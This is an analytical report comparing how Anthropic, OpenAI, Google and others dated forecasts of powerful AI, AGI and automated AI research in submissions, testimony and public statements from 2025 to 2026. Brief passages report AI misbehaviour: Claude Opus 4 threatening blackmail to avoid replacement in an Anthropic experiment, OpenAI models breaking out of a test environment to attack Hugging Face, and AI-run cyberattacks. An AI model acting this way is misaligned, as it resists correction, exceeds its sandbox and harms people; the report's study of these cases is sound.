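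Anthropic, Google, Amazon and IBM all commented, but Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025) quoted no timeline claim from any of them. Anthropic asked for public funding for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and wrote of "increasingly powerful systems" without saying when they would come. IBM, which had already answered the Action Plan request in a letter dated 28 February (IBM, 2025), wanted the government to fund research on alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most leading models. Its stated aim was to secure American dominance "well into the coming decades". Someone who expected AI to outdo Nobel Prize winners by 2029 would be unlikely to plan research decades ahead, though IBM didn't say it disagreed with anyone.

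In September, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. OpenAI's letter of 27 October was probably a reply. In March, Lehane had written that the industry was approaching AGI, and the mission statement at the end of that letter referred only to AI. The October letter drops the claim and mentions AGI only when describing OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Lehane also did not repeat Altman's forecast from the Senate hearing, although it was already public. The reason may simply be that the forecast was less relevant to a letter about regulations and power lines.

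The October letter also mentions 2030, again as the year by which China aims to lead the world in AI. In the same letter, Lehane promised that OpenAI would help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030. His other dated figures were about money, workers and electricity. The boldest was an internal OpenAI estimate that an initial $1 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to GDP growth over three years. This forecast is conditional on the spending and doesn't require AI to reach any particular level of ability. Much of the effect might come from the construction itself.

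The table sets out the claims about capability and its effects from the Action Plan comments and OpenAI's October letter.

| Company | Capability or effect named | Date | Verb | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March (introduction) | Powerful AI | By 20 January 2029 | "will be built" | None |
| Anthropic, March (body) | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "could emerge" | "Current research trajectories" and Amodei's essay |
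| Anthropic, March | Dramatic advances, especially in biology and cyber | Within two to four years | "anticipate" | Tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Anthropic, March | Visible, large-scale economic effects | Beginning in 2025 | "will likely mark" | Records of how people use Claude |
| OpenAI, March | AGI | None | "approaches" | Three scaling principles |
| OpenAI, March | Higher productivity | Over the next decade | "could drive" | None specific to the decade |
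| Google, March | AGI | None | None ("progress toward") | None |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, March | None that PYMNTS reported | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, October | AGI, in the mission statement only | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, October | More than 5% in additional GDP growth from the first $1 trillion invested | Over three years | "could result in" | An internal analysis |

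## What have company witnesses told legislators since 2025?

In 2025, witnesses from OpenAI and Anthropic gave Congress dates for human-level AI or something close to it. Sam Altman wrote in May that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI before President Trump leaves office. In June, Jack Clark of Anthropic testified that it could be possible to build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, then left out most of his qualifications when he answered questions. Another Anthropic witness repeated the company's January 2029 deadline to the Senate in December. A Google executive who testified in June 2026 gave no date for comparable AI, and no member of the subcommittee asked for one.

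### Altman's forecasts, year by year

In his written statement for the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 8 May 2025, Altman wrote of AGI that OpenAI was "now confident that we'll reach that milestone during President Trump's time in office", which had just over 44 months left. He did not make the forecast conditional on anything, such as continued investment or enough electricity. He omitted it and his other dated forecasts from his opening remarks.

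Altman gave a firm date but defined the capability loosely, because his "weakly defined" AGI only has to work at human level "in many fields". If models in January 2029 have been solving hard problems in many fields for years but still can't run a hospital ward, people could disagree about whether his prediction came true without misreading him. His "we'll" could also mean either OpenAI or the AI field as a whole.

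Anthropic had given the White House the same deadline two months earlier, with a much fuller definition. The match is weaker corroboration than it looks, because the deadline is the end of a presidential term, and two technical extrapolations would be unlikely to both land on a political date. More likely, each company had a rough range of years in mind and chose a deadline that the people now in office would care about.

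Altman also gave an example of progress for each of the next three calendar years. For 2025, he promised that "we will release" tools that can handle sophisticated software engineering, along with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as making doctor's appointments or helping to run a business. This was a plan for products whose release OpenAI controlled, with less than eight months left in the year. The promise was also easier to keep because Altman set no standard for "handle". An agent that books the right appointment only four times in five might count, even if most patients would find it too unreliable to use.

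He went further in the next sentence, writing that these agents "will be super assistants" able to work with people in every industry, doctors in all specialties and scientists in every field. He didn't hedge this forecast of how well the products would work.

The examples for the later years are much weaker. In 2026, AI "may unlock a new wave of scientific breakthroughs" by designing experiments in climate, health and national security. In 2027, robots "could" extend the productivity gains to the physical world by taking over routine tasks.

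Altman's wording therefore weakens as the dates get later, from "will" to "may" to "could", as a careful forecaster's would. The exception is AGI, which he was "confident" about even though it has the latest date and is by far the most ambitious item. This may be partly because it is easier to be confident that something will happen by a deadline than in a particular year. New medicines and working robots also depend on laboratories, factories and regulators that OpenAI doesn't control, while AGI in Altman's loose sense may not. If so, AGI could arrive on his schedule and change much less in the physical world than senators would have assumed from the word.

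### How Clark's date changed during one hearing

Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, testified before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. He wrote in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) that he believed powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He had not given a date for AGI when he testified for OpenAI in 2018.

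This sentence contains two hedges. "Buildable" means that someone is able to build the system, whether or not anyone has, and "could be" makes even that only a possibility. Clark also defined powerful AI more loosely than Anthropic had in March, when it listed four properties for the White House. He described "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities" and repeated the company's image of a country of geniuses in a datacenter. An Anthropic model two releases later might have met the first description but fallen far short of the second.

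Clark read the forecast aloud, almost unchanged, in his opening statement. He returned to the timing of powerful AI with four members, none of whom had asked when it would arrive, according to the official transcript of the hour-and-40-minute hearing, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

Representative Darin LaHood asked whether there was a middle ground in the dispute over barring states from regulating AI. Clark replied that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so", and that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026. When Representative Seth Moulton later raised the same dispute, Clark told him that very powerful systems would come in "single-digit years", and that it was hard to convey how little time there was to act.

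Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether companies like Anthropic should help pay for the infrastructure they rely on. Clark said that if Anthropic was right about what was coming "in several years", people would need to take a fresh look at how the technology was changing society. He thought they should be ready for that conversation "in 3 or 4 years or so". Representative Ro Khanna asked when the government needed to have safety tests ready. Clark said ideally within a year, since by the timelines he had given, "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

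| Occasion | Clark's words | Date implied | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and opening statements | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "I believe", "could", "buildable" |
| To LaHood | "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so" | About the end of 2026 | "We believe", "or so" |
| To LaHood, next sentence | "End of 2026 is when we expect" it | End of 2026 | "we expect" |
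| To Moulton | "are going to get built in single-digit years" | Any time up to mid-2034 | "we believe" |
| To Tokuda, on social change | "in 3 or 4 years or so" | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | "if we are right" |
| To Khanna | "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None |
| Written answers, September | "the 2026-2027 window when we expect" it | January 2026 to December 2027 | "we expect" |

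Most of the dates are consistent. Eighteen months from the hearing is late December 2026, which falls within the range Clark gave in his written statement and repeated to Khanna. "Single-digit years" is also consistent with that range, because it covers anything under ten years. But a legislator who heard only the answer to Moulton could reasonably have planned for 2033.

Clark's answer to Tokuda fits his other answers if he meant that society would need to debate the effects one and a half to two and a half years after the technology arrived. That gap is sensible, since businesses take time to adopt new tools. However, he also seemed to say that the systems themselves were several years away, and his sentence is garbled enough in the transcript to support either reading. This was the only answer in which he explicitly allowed that Anthropic might be wrong.

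Clark gave his nearest date when he was urging Congress to act, and his most distant when a member asked what companies should pay for. One hearing is too little evidence to conclude that he chose his dates to suit his purpose. He also gave Moulton a vague date while making the same argument he had made to LaHood, which fits poorly with a plan to sound urgent whenever he wanted Congress to act.

The verbs are much less consistent than the dates. "Could be buildable" is compatible with a 10 percent chance, whereas people who "expect" something usually think it more likely than not. Clark dropped the "could" in his answer to LaHood and left it out again when he restated the forecast. By the time he answered Khanna, he was presenting the unhedged version as what he had been saying all along. Legislators often make a forecast sound more certain when they repeat it, but here the witness did so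 himself. He also went from "I believe" in his prepared text to "we believe" in his answers, which turned a personal opinion into the company's.

Taken at face value, Anthropic's March submission to the White House implied about even odds of powerful AI by the end of 2027. If Clark's statement to LaHood meant better than even odds by the end of 2026, he had moved the company's forecast forward by a year in under four months. He was more likely speaking loosely, but the members had no way of knowing that.

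### What the committee could have asked

No member asked what would count as powerful AI or why Clark had settled on late 2026. Each had five minutes to cover many topics, including chip smuggling, electricity and jobs. Representative Nathaniel Moran raised AI that does its own research without asking for a date, and Clark didn't give one.

The other two witnesses were less sure about timing. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said it was "difficult, if not impossible, to predict" how the competition over AI would develop. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said nobody knew when AGI might arrive. But he also mentioned a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI may come sooner than anyone is prepared for, and he thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive in the next several years. No one asked the three men to compare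 their views.

Clark gave no evidence for his date, though the addendum to his written statement included some relevant test results. He reported scores out of 100 on a set of Anthropic evaluations on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, scored over 80. An updated model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored about 22, up from 17 for the original.

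Clark therefore could compare models, which Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony on biology didn't do, and the newer Claude scored much higher. He used the scores to show how far DeepSeek lagged and didn't connect them with his forecast. They would have supported only a small part of it. A test with a maximum score of 100 can't measure much more progress once a model has passed 80, and skill with pathogens is weak evidence that a model can match Nobel Prize winners in mathematics or engineering.

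Clark was more consistent about electricity. He gave the same figure, 50 gigawatts by or in 2027, in his written statement and in two answers, but described it variously as what the government must build, what the AI industry needs and what frontier AI would use. Brockman had been similarly specific about computing power in 2018. Companies find it easier to forecast the resources they will need than the AI they will be able to build with them.

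### Anthropic's written answers in September

The written follow-up is a useful check on spoken testimony, because people often drop a "could" when they speak. Clark (2025) answered questions from Moulton and Representative Haley Stevens in *Questions for the Record* on 10 September, 11 weeks after the hearing. He mostly uses "we" to mean Anthropic.

Neither member had asked about timing. Stevens asked which gaps in export controls were most urgent to close, and Clark answered by discussing the H20, an Nvidia chip that the US government had recently decided to license for sale to China. He warned that large-scale exports would help China during "the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge". The forecast comes in a subordinate clause at the end of his answer, as if everyone already accepted it.

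Anthropic therefore kept the word "expect" in a document it had plenty of time to check, so the word is hard to dismiss as a slip of the tongue. But the range of dates had widened, and the forecast could now come true as late as December 2027 instead of early 2027. If "expect" means better than even odds, the September answer roughly matches what the March submission implied, and the answer to LaHood looks like the outlier.

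Clark didn't mention that he had changed the range or explain why, so a reader comparing the documents would need to do this arithmetic. He also wrote of "very powerful AI systems" without defining them. At the hearing he had used "powerful AI", "extremely powerful systems" and "truly transformative technology" interchangeably, so it is unclear whether the September forecast is about the same thing as the June one.

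### Chhabra in December 2025

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified on 2 December to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that covers East Asia and cybersecurity. In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025) wrote that "powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration". Anthropic had used the same words, also without a hedge, in the introduction to its March submission. The repetition shows that the company still stood by the claim nine months later, but it doesn't add an independent opinion.

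Chhabra added that these systems "will have transformative capabilities that accelerate economic growth and reshape national security". This forecast about effects was also unqualified. He didn't define powerful AI, so senators who had not read the company's earlier documents couldn't have known that the term meant something as demanding as outdoing Nobel Prize winners.

Chhabra didn't mention the 2026-2027 window. He came closest when he referred to capabilities "we can expect to emerge in the next few years". The omission is striking in a statement about how urgently Congress should act, because the window Clark had described in September was, taken literally, a month away. The audience doesn't explain the omission, since Clark had also spoken to a committee concerned with China and had also asked it to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

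Chhabra's version was less alarming than Clark's but easier to test, because it set a deadline. Anthropic may have become less sure of the early date, or Chhabra may have thought the deadline was enough.

Chhabra relied more on past events. He reported that in September 2025 Anthropic had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. He said AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and people stepped in only for strategic decisions. He predicted that sophisticated attacks would keep getting easier, but gave no date.

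An incident like this is easier to verify than a forecast, because investigators can examine the logs and victims can confirm the attack. However, it shows only that AI could already do most of the work in one kind of operation. That makes a general system by 2029 somewhat more believable, but it isn't enough for a senator to judge whether to expect one in 2027 or 2035.

### Google and the industry's forum in June 2026

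On 4 June 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity. The witnesses included Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group. The chairman swore them in, so Joyce testified under penalty of perjury. The transcript of Clark's testimony, by contrast, shows no oath.

In the transcript published by Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Joyce gives no date for AGI, powerful AI or anything similar. She began by saying that Google had recently found its first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Her forecasts were about the near future, and she gave no years for them. She said attackers "may have the initiative in the short term" while defenders were still using AI to fix old software, and that AI agents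 would let attackers run more attacks at lower cost.

Joyce gave no date, but that is weak evidence of what Google believes, because her job is to track hackers and the members asked her about hospitals, water systems and Chinese models. Google also gave no date in its comments on the AI Action Plan.

No one else raised the subject, which is more surprising. A year earlier, Clark had told another House committee to expect transformative technology at the end of 2026, now less than seven months away. Members spoke repeatedly about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company had held it back from general release, but nobody asked whether it was the kind of system Clark had predicted or whether his forecast still held.

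Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so he came closer than any other witness to speaking for the industry. He told the subcommittee that the ability of current models to find and exploit flaws was "clearly in line with empirical forecasts from over a year ago". By his count, this was the third time, after ChatGPT and DeepSeek, that AI had surprised policymakers but not experts in the past three or four years.

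Meserole wanted companies and the government to share more information, so that officials would learn of new capabilities before they arrived. He said experts had seen Mythos coming, but he didn't name the forecasts that had proved right. He also gave no new forecasts, including for 2027, and no member asked him for any.

### The New York City Council in October 2026

Four developers sent staff to a New York City Council hearing on AI risks on 5 October 2026. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff, according to a list published beforehand in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sent no one despite a subpoena, and that the council's speaker,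 Julie Menin, planned to go to court over it.

The company witnesses told the council that their systems were already improving people's daily lives and that they were intensely focused on safety, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). Stan summed up their testimony by noting that they couldn't put a number on the worst-case risk, and *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) summarized it in much the same way. Neither summary mentions a date for powerful AI or AGI. This is weak evidence that no company gave one, because the hearing had 106 speakers and lasted about ten hours, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

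A company that gives no probability of catastrophe may not have a reliable one, and "I don't know" can be an honest answer. But OpenAI and Anthropic had told Congress that they were "confident" of AGI or that powerful AI "will be built", and those statements also depend on probabilities that nobody can measure directly.

Former employees were more willing to give numbers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. People who leave a company and then testify about its dangers are not a random sample of its staff, so their estimates are a poor guide to what their former colleagues believe. But they show that insiders can give such estimates when they choose to.

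Five days earlier, another former insider, Daniel Kokotajlo, had testified to a Senate subcommittee. He used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly so that he could speak more freely. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) recounts telling the subcommittee that AI companies were trying to automate their whole research process, and that he would guess "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that they would succeed. A single outcome can't prove a 50 percent forecast wrong, but the senators at least knew how likely he thought success was. Altman's deadline for AGI falls three weeks after the end of 2028, but his "confident" could have meant a probability of 70 percent or 95 percent.

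## What do the formal documents say about AI doing AI research?

No developer seems to have given the US government a date for automated AI research in a formal document. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave dates for broader kinds of AI. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies told Washington that the leading developers believed they "could be close" to automating research, but they didn't name a year. Congress received its most explicit estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already left OpenAI.

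Powerful AI, as Anthropic defines it, would rival the best computer scientists, so a developer that had it could presumably use it to do most of its research. An official could therefore have treated Anthropic's January 2029 deadline for powerful AI as a rough deadline for automated research too. But research might be automated well before powerful AI arrives, since an AI system could be excellent at training other models and still be hopeless at biology. A government would want to know the earlier date, because AI that does research might bring forward everything else on the schedule.

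### Moran's question to Clark

In March 2025, OpenAI's Lehane told the White House that the calendar time needed to improve a model "keeps decreasing". He didn't mention AI systems that do research, and improvement can also get faster because a company hires more people, buys more chips or finds better algorithms.

Three months later, Representative Nathaniel Moran told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that, as he understood it, AI systems would "soon" be able to conduct their own research and development. He asked Jack Clark of Anthropic how the United States could make the best use of this while keeping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability.

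Clark called AI doing AI research "a fundamental opportunity and challenge". He wanted the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese systems could do it and the government to study the risks with American companies. He neither endorsed nor corrected Moran's use of "soon".

His example of a risk was an AI system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" and is given the job of designing its successor. The blackmail came from an experiment that Clark described in his written testimony. Anthropic had made Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark wrote that the situation was extreme and that Anthropic hadn't seen such behaviour in the real world.

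Moran then asked Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network what red line China must not be allowed to cross. Beall said it was an AGI-level system that could build its own successors, and Moran "absolutely" agreed. Neither discussed how far away the line was or how anyone would know a company had crossed it.

Clark had given no date for automated research, but minutes later he gave the next speaker, Representative Ro Khanna, a date for powerful AI. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, because Khanna asked "by when" the government needed safety tests, while Moran had asked how to manage a technology.

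### A test of speeding up training

The addendum to Clark's written testimony included a measurement of one part of AI research. Anthropic had asked several models to write code to speed up the training of another language model. Clark reported the median speed-up for each model and compared it with what an experienced software engineer achieved. The last column of the table converts his percentages into the new length of a training run that originally took ten hours.

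| Who wrote the code | Median speed-up | A ten-hour run would take |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.4% | 9 hours 58 minutes |
| DeepSeek R1, updated (May 2025) | 8.5% | 9 hours 13 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 (October 2024) | 26.25% | 7 hours 55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 200% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Experienced engineer | 400% | 2 hours, or 2 hours 30 minutes |

The engineer has two possible times because Clark's units are ambiguous. A speed-up of 0.4 percent can only mean that the code ran 0.4 percent faster than before, so 200 percent should mean three times the original speed and 400 percent five times. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a public report from the following year, gives about 3x for Claude Opus 4 and 4x for a skilled person on what looks like the same test. If it is the same test, whoever prepared the addendum probably converted 3x to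 a 200 percent increase but 4x to 400 percent of the original speed. A legislator who compared 200 with 400 would have thought Claude was half as good as the engineer, when its code may have run three-quarters as fast.

The test measures time, so nobody has to judge whether the work was impressive, and Anthropic could repeat it on each new model. The results show that Claude improved a great deal in the seven months between Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a model to overtake the engineer fairly soon.

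Clark didn't extend it. He used the figures, like his pathogen scores, to show that DeepSeek was behind, and they do support that claim, since the updated R1 did worse than a Claude model released seven months earlier. He didn't mention them when Moran asked about automated research, though they were the most relevant evidence he had brought.

These results wouldn't have given Moran a date. Anthropic's staff had chosen the problem, supplied the starting code and defined success, whereas a researcher also has to work out which problems are worth attempting. Clark didn't report how long the models or the engineer had, how many attempts each model made, or how widely the results varied around the median. The size of the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic later warned that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup".

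This test is of little use for predicting timing, because a model can easily beat people at it long before it can run a research programme. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52x, or 13 times the skilled person's 4x. Two months later, Anthropic still wrote that AI able to build its own successor did not exist.

### Anthropic's June 2026 report

Clark and his Anthropic colleague Marina Favaro wrote *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026. Although the paper was not sworn testimony or a submission to any agency, it addressed policymakers as well as researchers, and Anthropic cited it a month later when it backed the employees' letter to the government.

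Favaro and Clark wrote that recursive self-improvement wasn't inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". That claim is almost impossible to prove wrong, because they didn't specify which institutions they meant or when those institutions would be ready. A timeline in the report labels the stages of Anthropic's work with years, such as 2023 to 2025 for chatbots, but it labels the stage at which AI agents build and train models themselves "20XX?".

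Favaro and Clark did make a dated forecast about something narrower, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. They wrote that if the trend held, AI "could" do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The models succeed only about half the time at these lengths, so the forecast does not mean that AI would do such tasks reliably.

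They also wrote that progress was accelerating, with task length now doubling every four months instead of seven. In their own examples, however, growth slowed from about 22-fold in the first year to 8-fold in the second, though three models are too few to establish a trend. In August 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, still used a doubling time of about seven months. Starting from 12 hours in March 2026, AI would reach two-week tasks (80 working hours) in 2027 at either rate, in about February at the faster one and October at the slower one.

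It is less clear whether a model that can do two weeks of assigned work can also decide what to work on. Favaro and Clark wrote that "large performance gaps persist" in Claude's judgement about goals. To measure this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

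This is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. In the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still evidence of progress, though it covers only five months and a Claude model did the judging.

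A separate experiment came closer to a whole research project. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It measured the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, and scored the agents by how much of that gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of it in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products.

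Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark thought the true figure was lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains.

Even a large gain on most tasks can leave the whole process fairly slow. Favaro and Clark explained this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if AI does 90 percent of the work 50 times faster, the whole process becomes about 8.5 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would be only ten times faster.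 Anthropic had already run into this problem, because its staff couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. They thought progress was unlikely to stall, and that Anthropic was "likely heading into" a future in which AI does much of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. They called the third, full recursive self-improvement, "plausible". They gave no probabilities or dates for any of the three, so a policymaker could not tell from their account how long there was to prepare.

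They also didn't repeat the date for powerful AI that Clark had given the House a year earlier, which was by then about six months away. Powerful AI would need good judgement about which problems to pursue, the area where the report found Claude weakest.

### OpenAI's letters to Congress

OpenAI wrote to the same House committee on 12 February 2026. The letter was titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", according to Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony by a policy director at the America First Policy Institute. Mahmood named no individual signatory. The letter was mainly about distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using distillation to copy its models.

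Three accounts of the letter quote no date for automated research: Mahmood's, the think tank FDD's summary *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), and a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). All three focus on the alleged theft, so they might have left out a remark about timing.

One of OpenAI's complaints bears on AI doing AI research. According to Mahmood, OpenAI reported that the copiers had moved beyond collecting its models' answers and were also using the models to filter training data and to stand in for the people who give a new model feedback. These are ordinary parts of building a language model, so OpenAI was telling Congress that AI already did some of this work at its rivals, but that doesn't show when AI might do the rest.

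Lehane (2026) signed another OpenAI letter on 26 May, addressed to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. He argued that the government should secure its own supply of computing power, because models were improving "on a timescale of months" and new computing facilities took much longer to build. Any delay, he wrote, could leave defenders still preparing for the last jump in capability when the next one arrived. Lehane didn't mention automated research, which would have strengthened his argument considerably because it might make models improve even faster.

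That summer, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it would keep pursuing recursively self-improving AI before it had guardrails to prevent a recurrence. In a follow-up letter, he complained that OpenAI's reply was "silent" on the question. He did not ask when OpenAI expected to succeed.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

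On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement's central claim is that the world's leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

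The sentence gives no date, and "close" could mean one year or five. The signers didn't define "automating", so the claim might cover a laboratory where people still choose the experiments or one where they do nothing. They added that it was "hard to predict exactly how much" automation would speed up progress.

Unusually, the employees who signed also vouched for what their companies believed instead of stating their own beliefs. Some were in a good position to know what their companies believed. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior figures from Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Clark also signed.

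A GitHub user copied the list of signatures on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It then had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 came from staff at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,300 by early August.

These are large numbers for a public letter but a small share of the workforce. thezvi quoted an estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The estimate is rough because it relied on LinkedIn for the size of each company. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed about the timing, disliked the request, or not wanted their names on the letter.

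Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, which makes it the closest thing to a joint statement by developers on automated research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. However, OpenAI's endorsement was vaguer than the letter. The company wrote that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future".

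The letter committed its signers to so little about timing that people with different views could sign it. Some were more specific in the comments they published alongside their names. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway recursive self-improvement, "plausible within the next two years". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow AI down.

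Fist and colleagues, summarising the letter nine days after publication, stated its first claim more firmly than the letter had. Their version was "Frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI R&D", which dropped "believe" and "could be" and added "fully". They also pointed out that the signers gave no specific justification for the claim. To find any dates, they had to turn to what executives had said elsewhere, such as Altman's target of a "true automated researcher" by March 2028.

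### Kokotajlo's odds

Kokotajlo personally guessed that there was an even chance of research being automated by the end of 2028. The companies had left out estimates of this kind. In his spoken statement on 30 September 2026, he said that AI now wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies were starting to train AI to do "the whole research process, not just the coding". He and his team thought the companies could succeed "any year now".

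He also explained more clearly than the July signers what success would mean. He told the senators that people at an AI company now act like managers of AI employees. After automation, he said, they would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on explanations written by AI to understand what was happening. A company whose researchers still chose each experiment would not fit that description, so senators would have some basis for deciding at the end of 2028 whether automation had happened.

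Kokotajlo doesn't represent a developer; he runs the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. Like the companies, he had a policy to promote: he was asking Congress to make them shift computing power away from automating research. His old job at OpenAI gives his guess some weight, but he no longer sees the company's unreleased models or internal test results, and his spoken statement didn't explain how he arrived at 50 percent. The other former employees who gave explicit odds in testimony that autumn, Alex Turner and Jacob Coxon, were estimating the chance that people would lose control of AI, not when AI would take over research.

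Fist and colleagues also reported a later outside forecast from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Using a simple model based on trends in AI progress, METR estimated that more than 99 percent of AI research tasks would be automated in 2032. METR was counting tasks, while Kokotajlo was guessing when AI would run the whole process, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable. But a company that still needs people for one task in a hundred hasn't automated the whole process, so Kokotajlo's even odds by 2028 look early beside METR's estimate.

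## Are developers more careful in formal documents than in public?

Developers are not consistently more careful in formal documents than in public. When Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly the same forecast to the government and to the public, the government sometimes got the more cautious version and sometimes the bolder one. Altman told a journalist that AGI would "probably" arrive by January 2029, and four months later he told the Senate he was "confident" that it would.

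A more regular difference is that the companies leave subjects out of formal documents that they discuss in public. Altman wrote about superintelligence on his blog and used a livestream to announce a target date for automating OpenAI's research. OpenAI left both subjects out of the testimony and the White House letter closest in time to those statements.

A fair test compares a formal document with a public statement from the same company, made around the same time, on the same capability. Few pairs meet all three conditions, and the pairs below meet them to varying degrees.

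### Anthropic's announcement was firmer than its submission

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its website announcement of the submission said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Both texts describe the same capability, using the same four properties. But the announcement uses "will" instead of "could", and it gives a date range rather than only an earliest date.

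If "expect" means better than even odds, the announcement implied that powerful AI was more likely than not to arrive by about March 2027. The whole submission, taken at face value, implied only even odds of arrival by around the end of 2027.

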